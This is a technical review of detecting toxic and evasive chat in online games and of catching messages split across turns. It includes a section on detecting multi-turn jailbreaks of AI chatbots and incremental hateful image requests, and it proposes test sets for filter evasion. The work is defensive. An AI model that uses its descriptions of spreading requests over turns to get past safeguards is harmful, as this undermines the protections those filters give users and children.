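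Some of the benefit from history may come from spam, which made up 36% of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege. Often only the previous lines show that a message is repeated. In For Honor, another Ubisoft game, spam was 11% of the toxic lines, and history and codes together raised F1 by 3.2 points, compared with 5.9 in Rainbow Six Siege. That fits the explanation, but the games differ in other ways, and the researchers don't report the gain for each type of toxicity.

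The full model gained little on the other two datasets. F1 rose from 84.05% to 84.53% on Dota 2 chat and from 94.45% to 95.47% on comments under news articles. Yang and colleagues suspect the data is the reason. The Dota 2 collection contains only public chat, and the people who labelled the news comments didn't take the surrounding discussion into account. If labels don't depend on context, a model has little to gain from reading it. A studio that wants a conversation-level classifier therefore has to show its annotators the conversation.

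In a sample of 100 toxic texts that ToxBuster missed, 65 contained misspellings and only five were toxic because of their context. When a player misspells a word, as in "bananna", better normalisation would probably help more than a longer chat history.

### From the test set to live games

The F1 scores above are averages weighted by the number of lines in each class. Harmless lines make up two-thirds of the Rainbow Six data, so they get two-thirds of the weight, and rare, serious classes barely affect the score. The full model found only 29% of the text that endangered a minor and 23% of the threats.

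Recall falls further when a studio wants few false alarms. With the threshold set for 90% precision, ToxBuster still found 67% of the spam, but only 14% of the hate and harassment, 7% of the text that endangered a minor and 1% of the insults.

ToxBuster appears to work better when it judges players after a match, since a toxic player usually sends more than one line it could catch. Over one week, at the same setting, it flagged 82% of the players whom others had reported for their chat. But it flagged 29% of all players, and only about 15% of those had a chat report against them. Many of the flagged players without a report may well have been toxic, because players often don't report toxic chat. The game also accepted only one reason per report, so someone who both cheated and swore might be reported only for cheating. Without a moderator's verdict on each player, there is no way to tell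 how many of the flags were correct.

*Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) describes ToxBuster's successor, which is in use at Ubisoft. One model replaces the separate models for each game. It still reads earlier chat, up to the same limit of 512 tokens, and a marker at the start of the input identifies the game. Putting the marker before the history raised the average score across two games from 42.48% to 43.16%, but putting it just before the new line lowered the score to 41.84%.

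Those scores look much worse than the original ToxBuster's because they are macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. On one game, the same model had a weighted F1 of 82% and a macro F1 of 45%.

In production, the model identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a penalty. This shows that a game company can run a context-reading classifier on real chat, but how well it works is unclear because the researchers don't say how many people play the games, how many offenders the model misses or how many innocent players it flags. They also didn't test whether players can get round it.

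### How much context is enough?

In *Harnessing Synergy in Context and Emoji for Joint Detection*, Hu, Byrne and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where more context stops helping. They used forum discussions because real private conversations are hard to get, and ten annotators labelled the discussions for harms such as cyberbullying, self-harm and grooming. Detection improved gradually as the context window grew to 16 sentences, then levelled off.

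This doesn't mean a studio should use a window of 16 chat lines. If a forum sentence has 15 words, 16 of them contain as many words as 75 lines of Rainbow Six chat. Busy rooms also move quickly. At the rates in the Roblox recordings, between 1,500 and 6,000 lines an hour, 16 lines go by in 10 to 38 seconds. If someone waited 40 seconds between two pieces of a message, the first would no longer be in the window when the second arrived. It may be safer to combine two histories, such as the sender's last dozen lines and the room's last few dozen.

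Context can make a message seem more harmful or less. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) describes two earlier experiments in which people labelled the same comments with and without the surrounding discussion. In one, seeing the discussion changed 5% of the labels on 250 Wikipedia comments, mostly from harmless to toxic. In the other, it reduced the share of 8,000 tweets that people called abusive from 18% to 10%. A filter that reads context may therefore catch more harmful messages and also clear innocent ones, such as "I'll kill you" in a shooter, where it is usually about the game.

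Nouri and colleagues used about 25,000 Reddit comments, which annotators had labeled after seeing the whole preceding thread. In a third of the abusive cases, context was critical to the annotators' decision. For example, "No u" looks like a harmless retort, but it was part of a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult.

Many earlier models read a thread as one long text, with inconsistent results. Nouri and colleagues instead represented it as a graph, linking each comment to the one it answers. They kept only what a person would normally see when writing a reply: the original post, the five most popular responses to it, the best reply to each of those, and the chain leading to the comment being judged. Half of these graphs had nine comments or fewer, and none had more than 25. The model turns each comment into a list of numbers, then updates that list using the linked comments,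 having learned how much weight to give each one. It outperformed both a model without context and models that read the thread as one text.

Game chat usually has no reply links, so a studio would have to infer them from names, timing and teams. It's easier to give the classifier whatever is still on the recipient's screen, such as "ban" and "an". But choosing comments by what was visible wasn't significantly better than taking the most recent ones, so a studio could start with the most recent messages.

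Longer inputs can also make detection worse. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random and asked three language models to list the harmful ones by number. In the main tests, inputs ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the inputs got longer. The models did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. They were also generally more reliable with harmful sentences near the beginning, whereas the newest message in a chat log comes at the end.

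A split message of three lines makes up 6% of a 50-line block but 25% of a 12-line window. This is only a weak argument for short windows, because the sentences in this experiment were complete and unrelated to each other, so the models didn't have to combine them. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and current ones may do better.

The same experiment gives a reason not to go back to judging single lines, because the models flagged far too many sentences that way. Llama 3, for example, called 37% of a set of Wikipedia comments toxic when the true share was 11%. Given many sentences at once, the models flagged a more realistic number but often picked the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a group of sentences helps a model estimate how many are harmful but not identify which ones.

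### Fifty lines at a time on Roblox

The Roblox audit gives the most direct evidence on how language models judge children's game chat in context. To choose a model for sorting their recordings, Kaushik and colleagues had two people label 2,000 blocks of 50 lines. After removing 33 blocks that weren't in English, the researchers had 1,680 safe blocks and 287 unsafe ones. They then tested four models they could run on their own computers, because they didn't want to upload the chat to an outside company.

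Each model read a block and chose one of four labels, from "absolutely safe" to "absolutely unsafe". Anything other than "absolutely safe" counted as a flag. The table gives the results when the instructions included labelled examples, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Unsafe blocks caught (of 287) | Safe blocks wrongly flagged (of 1,680) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 205 | 437 | 44% |
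| Phi-4 | 121 | 220 | 39% |
| Llama 4 | 171 | 586 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 248 | 1,083 | 31% |

The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a precision of 31.93%, a recall of 71.43% and an F1 of 44.13%. (The audit's main text gives the precision as 31.39%, but only 31.93% produces the printed F1.) Flagging every block would have given an F1 of about 25%, so the model was clearly useful. But it was far too inaccurate to block chat automatically, because about two out of three flags were wrong and it flagged about a quarter of all the safe blocks.

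Adding examples to the instructions raised Mistral's recall from 46% to 86% but lowered Llama 4's from 82% to 60%, so a studio can't assume that instructions tuned for one model will suit another.

Some of the false alarms come from counting even "possibly safe" as a flag. When the researchers applied gpt-oss-120b to the rest of their recordings, it labeled 33% of the blocks something other than "absolutely safe", but only 14% "absolutely unsafe". The researchers read a sample of that 14% and found that 73% were unsafe. Flagging only blocks labeled "absolutely unsafe" would remove many false alarms but miss more of the unsafe blocks.

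The instructions may have caused other mistakes. Besides mild swearing, they listed talk about being gay or lesbian as clearly unsafe, so a model that followed them could flag a teenager for mentioning their own sexuality. A studio shouldn't copy that rule.

However, the test may overstate how well the models perform. The researchers took examples from the blocks the models had misjudged and added them to the instructions. They then appear to have scored the models on the same set of blocks, including those examples.

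Even a model that scored perfectly on this task wouldn't be a good live filter, because a block may contain lines from a dozen players and the label doesn't identify the harmful message or its author. If a platform masked every line in a flagged block, it would silence bystanders and often the victim too. A live filter has to judge one new message and use the rest only as context, as ToxBuster does.

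None of these four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the table can't show how well a current model would do. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they can't remove disagreements about what counts as unsafe. Someone would have to repeat the test with clearer rules to find out how much of the problem remains.

### Requests spread over a conversation with an AI chatbot

Companies that run AI chatbots have a related problem with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to give help it is supposed to refuse. If a user spreads the request over several turns, each message may look harmless, and a filter that checks messages one by one can miss their combined purpose.

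*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step detector. First, a network summarizes each turn separately as a list of numbers. Then a smaller network reads the summaries in order, along with codes for who was speaking. The smaller network can also look back at individual words in any turn.

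The two steps save a lot of computation. Models of this kind normally compare every token with every other, so processing 24 turns of 256 tokens together would take 6,144 × 6,144, or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer. Processing the turns separately takes 24 × 256 × 256, or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively few.

The researchers tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations, for an F1 of 93.94%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models they tried, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

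The comparison favours the detector, because the researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations, some from the same public collections as the test data. They removed duplicates, but the training and test data still resemble each other. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company. Newer general models have come out since the comparison.

Jailbreaks also made up a very high share of the test, at 42%. If only one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 3% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

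When the researchers replaced the second network with a simple average of the turn summaries and left the first step unchanged, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. This result is relevant to any conversation-level filter, because an average ignores the order of the turns and dilutes the few that matter. Averaging lost much of the evidence even though the summaries contain far more than a single harmfulness score.

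### Weighing two explanations

A different method has the chatbot reason about the conversation before it answers. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to reread everything up to the user's latest message and note any signs of manipulation. The chatbot then writes an innocent explanation and a hostile one, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. It uses these to give the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2 it answers normally, at 3 it answers with caution, and at 4 or 5 it declines.

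In test attacks, TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero. Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% before the training to 14.5% after it. The trained chatbot still answered 93.3% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects in full, about as many as before. With a rival method that also has the chatbot reason before answering, the figure was 53.1%.

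Weighing both explanations could help in player chat, where innocent and dangerous requests can look alike. The middle option would also help, since a platform could show a warning in doubtful cases instead of blocking the message. But Miah and colleagues tested conversations between one user and one chatbot, so their results don't show how well the method would work among a dozen children talking at once.

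The same problem exists with pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies picture stories that people make with an AI image generator, one request at a time. Each picture can look ordinary while the sequence demeans a group of people. Existing detectors that examined the finished pictures found at most 67.5% of such stories.

The researchers' own monitor reads all the user's requests so far whenever a new one arrives, and stops the session if together they add up to something hateful. It caught 107 of 110 hateful stories (97.3%) and wrongly stopped two of 110 harmless ones (1.8%). The harmless stories had nearly the same characters and settings as the hateful ones, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by reacting to the subject.

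The monitor used the same language model that had detected 67.5% of the stories from the finished pictures, so the improvement may come partly from using written requests, which are easier to interpret than images. The test also included only 110 hateful stories, all adapted by the researchers, so the result might not hold for what real users write.

### A hidden purpose is different from a cut word

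In the chatbot studies, each turn usually makes sense by itself, and the harm comes from how the turns relate to each other. Joining them and searching for a forbidden string may find nothing, because the harmful request may never be stated in those words. Detection requires a model that can interpret the sentences and infer what they are leading to.

Understanding "ban", "an" and "a" separately doesn't help a detector find "banana" and may even mislead it. "Ban" means to forbid, so a summary of its meaning has little to do with fruit. The evidence is in the spelling, which a summary tends to lose. The two-step detector can look back at individual words, so it doesn't lose the pieces entirely, but its researchers trained it to recognise jailbreaks, not to rejoin split words. Exact matching on the joined text catches those words faster and more reliably.

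A chatbot company also has more time to act. The user's early messages do no harm by themselves, and the company can still refuse at the seventh turn, before the chatbot gives the dangerous answer. In player chat, the messages themselves are harmful, and the recipient has already read most of them by the time the last piece arrives.

The Roblox user who asked a child for a phone number split the word "number" over two lines. A classifier that reads the lines separately may not recognise the request, even if it can tell from the earlier conversation that the other person is young.

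A studio could handle this by giving the classifier the recent lines with their speakers, plus one extra line that joins the author's latest messages together. The model could then judge the complete word in context without having to reassemble it. None of these studies tried this. It would be fairly easy to test on ToxBuster, whose code is public. However, Ubisoft can't release the Rainbow Six and For Honor chat, so an outside team would need its own data.

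## Choosing which users and conversations to check more closely

A filter that read every message together with the 49 lines before it would have to read about fifty times as much text. Few platforms can run their best model on that much text, so they need a method that uses less computing power to choose which messages that model checks.

### What a fifty-line check costs

As an illustration, suppose the ordinary filter reads each message once, and a share s of the messages also gets a second check with a 50-line window. The total text read, compared with the ordinary filter alone, is:

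1 + 50 × s

In the Roblox recordings, about 4.6% of lines contained a mask, going by the counts for the four games. If only those lines triggered the second check, the total would be 1 + 50 × 0.046 = 3.3 times the original. (The audit's printed totals, which don't match its counts for the games, give 4.3% and a result of 3.2.)

| Messages that get the second check | Share of messages | Text read, compared with the original |
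|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| Masked lines | About 4.6% | 3.3 |
| An author's next three lines after a mask | About 13% | 7.5 |
| All | 100% | 51 |

A check on the masked line comes too early to catch most split messages, because the user sends the pieces afterwards, so the third row matters more than the second. The real share should be lower than the 13% in the third row, because that figure assumes masks are spread evenly across users, and they cluster among a few.

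The sum measures the amount of text checked, not the cost of checking it. If the slower model costs ten times as much per line, checking only masked lines would raise the bill to 23 or 24 times the original, depending on which of the audit's counts are right. Checking everything would raise it to 501 times the original.

A platform could also check each block of 50 lines once, which would only double the amount of text it has to check. But the result would often arrive long after the players had read the messages, and some split messages would span two blocks.

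### Roblox's filter since March 2026

The filter that Roblox described in March 2026 has three parts:

- **Rules** block specific content. Roblox can add a rule within minutes when something happens in the news.
- **Specialised models** handle particular tasks, such as finding words that Roblox doesn't allow. Roblox trained them from a larger model and keeps updating their real and simulated examples. They don't reason well, so they struggle with new slang.
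- **Very large models** judge the cases that leave the specialised models uncertain. Besides being slow, they make mistakes that often increase false positives, according to Roblox.

Roblox added the very large models in this update. It reports that the combination catches more leet speak and has cut missed attempts to share or ask for personal information by a factor of 20.

That is a big improvement, but Roblox hasn't published the rate before or after, so it is hard to tell how many attempts still get through. In PocketGamer.biz's interview *Roblox says “chat will remain off”* (2026), a Roblox manager said the company detects 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. If the improved filter misses 2% and the number of attempts hasn't changed, the old one missed 40%. But in 2025 Roblox was already quoting 98% from an internal test. If that figure applied to the old filter,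 the new one should catch 99.9%. The two claims probably come from different tests.

The design can still miss split messages, because the more ordinary a piece looks, the less likely it is to count as uncertain and be passed to the very large models. Pieces such as "ban", "an" and "a" look too harmless to be passed on, so improving those models wouldn't help.

To close the gap, something outside the message has to trigger a second check. A recent mask, joined text that nearly spells a blocked word, or something in the user's history could be enough.

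Roblox may already do some of this. In The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026), Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, describes the large models as assessing intent over time. This suggests the models read more than one message, but it doesn't show which messages reach them. According to TechSpot, Kaufman said in 2025 that Roblox's older filters looked at one line or "just a few lines of text".

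### How Sentinel follows a user over time

Since late 2024, Roblox has also run Sentinel, a system to find adults who may be grooming children. Sentinel collects chat in one-minute snapshots and compares each message with two sets of examples (Roblox, 2025). One set comes from long-standing users with no record of safety violations. The other has about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment.

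Sentinel turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures whether it is closer to a set of safe messages or a set of harmful ones. "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the safe set, and "Where are you from?" is closer to the harmful one. It takes a continued pattern of such questions, rather than a single one, to send a case to a person. Sentinel drops messages that don't resemble either set.

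It then looks at the spread of a user's scores. Someone who hides a few harmful messages among many friendly ones would have a low average, so Sentinel measures skewness, which shows whether a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest:

skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Suppose messages are scored from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). One player has 98 messages that score 0 and two that score 1. Another has 50 that score 0.01 and 50 that score 0.03. Both average 0.02, but the first player's skewness is about 6.9 and the second's is 0. The first player's skewness would stay the same if they sent twice as many messages in the same proportions, which is how Sentinel avoids treating talkative users as dangerous.

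Skewness works badly for someone who is harmful all the time. A player with 50 messages scored 0 and 50 scored 1 also has a skewness of 0. Catching such users requires another method, and Roblox says Sentinel also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples.

Trained analysts review each user Sentinel flags, and their decisions go back into the example sets. In the first half of 2025, the system helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Roblox credits this proactive approach with 35% of the cases it detected in that period. It hasn't said how many innocent users the analysts reviewed to find those cases.

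The reports include attempts to get round the chat filter, but Sentinel probably isn't good at recognising split words. It scores messages one by one, and would probably drop "ban", "an" and "a" because they are unlikely to resemble either set. Sentinel might still flag the user in the audit who asked a child for a phone number in pieces, because they had first asked about the child's school grade in plain words. A platform could then join the user's later messages and check them more carefully.

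### Using a record of earlier masks

Kaushik and Hasan recommend reading conversations instead of single messages, but they accept that doing so continuously for millions of users may cost too much. They propose using a slower model with a longer context window, perhaps supported by human moderators, to check users whom the filter has already stopped more than a certain number of times.

They would also share this history across games, so that a user blocked in one game would face stricter moderation in the next. Suppose a player sends two masked messages in each of four games. Two messages are little reason to act in any one game, but the total of eight is one more than the audit's cutoff for choosing which users to study. The average user in the recordings sent fewer than 20 messages, so separate records for each game would often contain too little to judge.

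This should be fairly easy for Roblox, because it runs the filter for every game on its platform. It would be much harder for an independent studio, which would have to exchange records with other companies.

The history should include what kind of rule each user broke. Masking four swear words isn't evidence that a user is likely to ask children for their addresses, but a platform that counts all masks together would treat that user the same as someone who masked four such requests.

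Kaushik and Hasan didn't test their proposal. It makes sense for the persistent users they studied, since a few users accounted for most of the masked messages. But a record of masked messages can't be used to identify someone who splits messages well enough that none are masked.

### Learning where to look in Call of Duty

In a large study of voice chat rather than text, Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025) compared selection by past behaviour with another method. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, used records from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, an online shooter. Before each match, a program chose which players' speech to monitor, to find as much toxic speech as possible with the least monitoring.

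The program was a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines has to choose between playing the best one so far and trying others that might pay more. A contextual bandit also gets some information before each choice. Here the choice was whether to monitor a player, and the information was eight facts known before the match:

- the player's skill
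- how that skill differed from their opponents' and from their teammates'
- whether they were playing with friends, and what share of the team those friends made up
- how many matches they had played in that session
- how many reports other players had filed against them in the past 24 hours, and how many they had filed themselves

The program monitored a player when

estimated chance of toxic speech + δ × uncertainty > c

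The program monitors a player when the estimated chance of finding toxic speech, plus δ times the uncertainty in that estimate, exceeds c. Here c is the cost of monitoring, relative to a reward of 1 for finding toxic speech, and δ sets how much the program explores. Suppose the estimated chance is 0.02%, the uncertainty is 0.01%, δ is 2 and c is 0.03%. The sum is 0.04%, so the program monitors the player, partly to learn more. If later data cut the uncertainty to 0.002%, the sum falls to 0.024% and the program stops monitoring similar players. Morrier and colleagues had the program update its estimates once a day, which is cheaper than updating them after every match.

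The data covered 15.6 million matches and 8.8 million players in the month after the game's release in November 2023. Each of the 207 million records covered one player in one match. An automatic voice-moderation tool had flagged about one record in 2,700 as toxic. The researchers replayed the records and revealed the tool's result only when a method selected that player for monitoring.

The best rival method monitored players at random and kept monitoring anyone it caught. The table shows how much of the toxic behaviour each method found:

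| Share of records monitored | Past behaviour | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0% | 32.0% |
| 30% | 47.7% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 66.0% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 97.9% |

At 30%, the bandit found about 50% more than the rival, but only about one in 1,100 of the records it monitored was toxic. It reduced the work but couldn't replace a precise check of what the players said.

Morrier and colleagues conclude that toxicity depends on circumstances and isn't just the habit of a few bad players. Their results support the first part, but past behaviour is still useful. Monitoring 30% of the records at random would find about 30% of the toxic speech. Following up on players already caught, who were fewer than 1% of all players, added nearly 18 percentage points. The bandit also used some history, since one of its eight facts was the number of recent reports against the player. The researchers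 did not test it with earlier penalties included, but they suggest this as a next step.

Playing with friends was the strongest clue. In one of the study's statistical models, players who did so had nearly five times the odds of toxic speech, with the other facts held equal. But friends may talk more, which would give the tool more speech to flag, and the eight facts don't include how much each player spoke.

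A text filter would need different clues, such as a recent mask, a run of very short lines or an adult talking to a child. It could also decide whether to check more closely after each message instead of once per match. The bandit would learn which clues make a second check worthwhile only if that check can recognise split messages. If the check misses them, the bandit would learn to skip the users who are best at splitting messages.

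### Users who get watched by mistake

A player's history of masked messages includes the filter's mistakes. Suppose every player breaks a rule once in 100 messages and the filter catches it. The filter also wrongly masks one message in 100 from players who write standard English, and five in 100 from players who write in a dialect it handles badly. If the platform more closely checks anyone with at least five masks in 100 messages, it would typically check the dialect writers and not the others, even though both groups break the rules equally often.

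If the masks fall at random, about 5% of the standard-English writers will reach that limit, compared with 71% of the dialect writers, even though both groups break the rules equally often.

A platform that mistakenly checks dialect writers more closely will find more of their real violations and may conclude that it was right to watch them. To find out whether they break more rules than other users, it has to check a random sample of all users in the same way. A bandit's exploration doesn't fully solve this problem, because it chooses uncertain cases rather than random ones.

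Sentinel's safe examples could have a similar problem because they come from users with no safety violations on their record. If a filter often penalises speakers of one dialect by mistake, fewer of them will qualify, and Sentinel will have fewer examples of their harmless chat to compare new messages with.

How much this matters depends on what the platform does to the users it selects. A better model can help people the filter has wrongly flagged, because it can classify their messages as harmless and release them. Lower thresholds or longer delays would make things worse for them. Kaushik and Hasan propose both a better model and stricter moderation, but a platform could adopt only the better model.

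It could also count only the violations that the better model or a person has confirmed, and delete any that a user successfully appeals. Old violations should count for less. With a half-life of one week, for example, each one loses half its weight every seven days:

weight = 0.5^(age in days / 7)

Six violations today would give a user a score of 6, which would fall to 3 after one week and 1.5 after two. If the threshold for closer checking is 2, the user returns to ordinary checks within two weeks unless they break the rules again.

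It is harder to let users appeal the closer checking itself, because they may not know about it. Telling them would be fairer, but it would also alert someone who is grooming a child, who could then open a new account. It seems reasonable to keep the selection private as long as it leads only to another check, but to explain any penalty and let the user appeal it.

Human reviewers can correct some of the remaining mistakes, but only if few cases reach them. Roblox handles 6.1 billion messages a day, so sending even one in 100,000 to its staff would give them 61,000 cases daily.

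### What the platform has to keep

Checking a conversation requires its earlier messages, and checking a user requires some of their history, but the platform doesn't need to keep both for the same length of time. It could hold ordinary chat for a minute or two, which is enough to join the pieces of a split message. The longer-term record of each user could contain only the dates and types of violations and whether someone confirmed them. The platform would keep the full text only when a person needs to review a case.

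Deleting a masked sentence limits what a data leak could reveal, but it also makes late appeals harder, because nobody can check whether the filter was right to mask it. One solution is to keep the text until the deadline for appeals, then delete it and any unconfirmed violations.

Two American settlements from April 2026 affect these choices. The Alabama Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) requires Roblox to keep communications involving minors unencrypted for four years. Roblox's filters can therefore read the chat and join messages on a server, which they couldn't do if only the users' devices could decrypt them. The agreement still requires Roblox to protect the personal information it stores, and lists encryption as one way to do so.

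The settlement also requires Roblox to keep monitoring users' behaviour and to publish moderation statistics every year. It doesn't require Roblox to report how often users get past the filter or how often the filter masks harmless messages. Roblox must also keep records under the settlement when the police make a legal request to preserve them, so automatic deletion needs an exception for those records.

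The Nevada Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026) lets Roblox keep personal information collected from a child only as long as reasonably necessary for a specific purpose. It doesn't set a limit in days, so Roblox would have to justify how long it keeps a child's chat history.

The judgment also requires Roblox to monitor long-term patterns in how people play and use the platform, and to ask for a new age check if these suggest that a user's recorded age is wrong. The user loses access to chat until they complete the check. Wrongly flagging someone's age could therefore be much worse for them than an extra check on their messages.

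Roblox has promised Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that it will tell users the outcome of their complaints and hire an independent auditor for its safety measures. The auditor could test whether the chat filter treats some groups of users worse than others, but eSafety's announcement doesn't list that among the auditor's tasks.

### New accounts

A user with a bad record can open a new account and start with a clean record. This weakens any system that relies on history, especially against someone determined to reach children.

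Age checks make it less convenient to return with a new account. Since January 2026, Roblox users have had to complete a facial age estimate or show identification before they can chat. But Roblox says it deletes the face images immediately after processing, so it presumably can't use them to recognise a returning user. Keeping the images would make that possible, but it would seriously reduce the privacy of millions of children.

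A less intrusive option is to check every new account more closely at first. If new accounts send 2% of all messages, giving each of those messages a 50-line check adds an average of 50 × 0.02 = 1 line of checking per message overall, as much as the ordinary filter does. Because most new users are innocent, the closer check should use a better model, not a lower threshold for flagging messages. A patient offender could behave well until the closer checks end, but would have to do so again with every new account.

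The bandit in the Call of Duty study avoids part of the problem because most of the eight facts it uses don't depend on a long history. A text filter could likewise check conversations between an adult and a child more closely, however old the accounts are.

### Languages with weaker tools

Roblox turned off chat in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East in September 2025, after talks with regulators, to give itself time to improve its Arabic tools. Chat was still off in the United Arab Emirates on 22 November 2026, when Al Shouk reported in The National that Roblox lacked effective tools for moderating Arabic chat. Two days earlier, Fouda (2026) reported in *Parents confront Roblox executive at World Police Summit over child safety* that the company disables features it can't review effectively.

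The policy protects children from messages that a weak filter would miss, but it also silences users who have done nothing wrong. It applies by region, so it affects even people there who chat in English, the language in which Roblox says its filter works best.

Kaufman told The National that Roblox wants Arabic models that can handle children's everyday speech as well as the formal language. According to PocketGamer.biz's interview, these models must also handle several dialects. Without such models, a system that selects users by their history could overlook offenders whose messages the filter can't interpret, and watch innocent users whose dialect the filter often masks.

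A platform that allows chat in several languages should measure errors separately for each language and dialect, and wait to use mask histories where the filter is often wrong. It could still join messages and look for phone numbers, since that depends less on understanding the language, but it would need to recognise different numerals and number words.

Roblox says chat will stay off in most of the Middle East until its Arabic tools come closer to the English ones. But the 98% figure is a poor target for catching split messages, because Roblox hasn't said how many of the attempts it covers were spread over several turns. An Arabic filter could match that figure and still miss a phone number sent one digit at a time.

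## Testing a filter against split messages

A vendor's detection rate for single messages doesn't show whether its filter can catch a word split across messages as "ban", "an" and "a". Public benchmarks for chat filters rarely include split messages, so a studio that wants to know has to test the filter itself.

### Metamorphic testing

Testing a filter normally requires people to read thousands of messages and decide which ones it should block. Metamorphic testing avoids much of that work. The tester takes a message that the filter already blocks, changes it in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict, and sends it again. If the filter blocks "I want a banana" but passes "I want a b4nana", one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The rule that the two verdicts should match is called a metamorphic relation.

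In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to text moderation. To find realistic changes, they had three annotators read 2,000 messages from public collections of tweets, spam texts, shopping comments and Chinese insults. The annotators judged 1,476 toxic, and thought the senders had deliberately altered 121 of those to get past a filter. The researchers turned these alterations into eleven relations.

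They then took texts that moderation software from Google, Baidu and Huawei had flagged, altered them, and counted how many got through. The highest error rate for any single alteration was 83.9% for Google and 82.5% for Huawei. For Baidu it was 51% according to the summary and 52.2% according to the detailed results. The table shows some of the rates for abusive text:

| Alteration | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
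|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviating the word | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Using a word that sounds similar | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Putting a space inside the word | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding one letter, as in "b\*nana" | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Adding harmless sentences around the text | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all three companies have had years to change their software. Some of the rates may also have been too high even then. MTTM abbreviates English words to their first letters, so "banana" would presumably become "b", which many readers wouldn't recognise. Annotators rated a sample of altered texts 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity, but that average covers all the alterations.

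The error rates also leave out texts that a filter missed before they were altered. Google's software flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts but only 168 of 537 sexual ones. Its error rate of 8.3% for sexual texts with added spaces therefore applies to less than a third of the sexual texts. Anyone who uses this method should also report how many of the original texts the filter caught.

### What the eleven relations leave out

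All eleven relations apply to a single text. Ten change its characters or words, and the eleventh surrounds it with harmless sentences in the same submission. Adding a space, which turns "banana" into "ban ana", is the closest to splitting a message.

The Baidu and Huawei products caught every text with added spaces, probably because they delete spaces before checking. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested them on Chinese, which doesn't normally put spaces between words, so deleting spaces does little harm. But deleting spaces doesn't help when a user splits the text across two messages.

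The researchers couldn't have found split messages among their 2,000 messages, because they picked sentences at random from collections of separate texts. If someone had split a word over three messages, the annotators would probably have seen only one piece.

Later work has extended the method to audio and to whole dialogues. In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered toxic recordings, for example by changing the pitch or adding noise. The highest error rates for five commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mortar, a tool that changes whole dialogues and checks how the changes affect a chatbot's answers. That is closer to what a chat filter needs, but Mortar tests the chatbot, not a filter that reads messages between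 people.

### A relation for split messages

The missing relation is simple to state. If a filter flags a text sent whole, it should also flag the same text when one author sends the pieces in order, by the last piece at the latest. For a text x cut into k pieces:

flag(x) = 1 ⇒ flag(x_j | x_1 … x_(j−1)) = 1 for at least one j ≤ k

The vertical bar means the filter may use the earlier pieces when it checks piece j. If the filter blocks "banana" but delivers "ban", "an" and "a", it fails the test. If it delivers the first two and blocks the third, it passes, although most readers can guess the word by then.

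The relation should apply only while readers can still put the pieces together, so the studio has to set a time limit for the test, as it does for a joining buffer.

A filter that blocks every short message would satisfy the relation. The test therefore needs a second relation, under which a harmless message that passes whole should also pass in pieces. Testers sometimes leave this out; *MTTM*'s error rates, for example, cover only toxic texts. Yet filters make both kinds of mistake. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries, found that they missed veiled hate speech and blocked people who were arguing against hate.

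### Building the test set

Testers can add harmless words such as "banana", "pineapple" and "fruit salad" to the blocklist on a test copy of the system instead of using real slurs, and made-up phone numbers instead of real ones. If the filter is based on a language model, they can add a rule against fruit to its instructions. A classifier trained on real abuse won't flag "banana", so the studio would have to test it with real examples in a closed system, or just check that the joined text reaches it.

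Each split message in the test set is a sequence of pieces, and the sequences should differ in several ways:

- **Cut points:** "ban" and "ana", but also "b", "anan" and "a". Some cuts should fall between the words of a phrase.
- **Time gaps:** a few seconds, half a minute, and longer than the filter's memory.
- **Other speakers:** none in some sequences, and one or more lines from other players in others.
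- **Filler:** a "lol" from the same author between two pieces.
- **Spelling:** some pieces with altered letters, since the users Kaushik and Hasan studied often combined splitting with other tricks.

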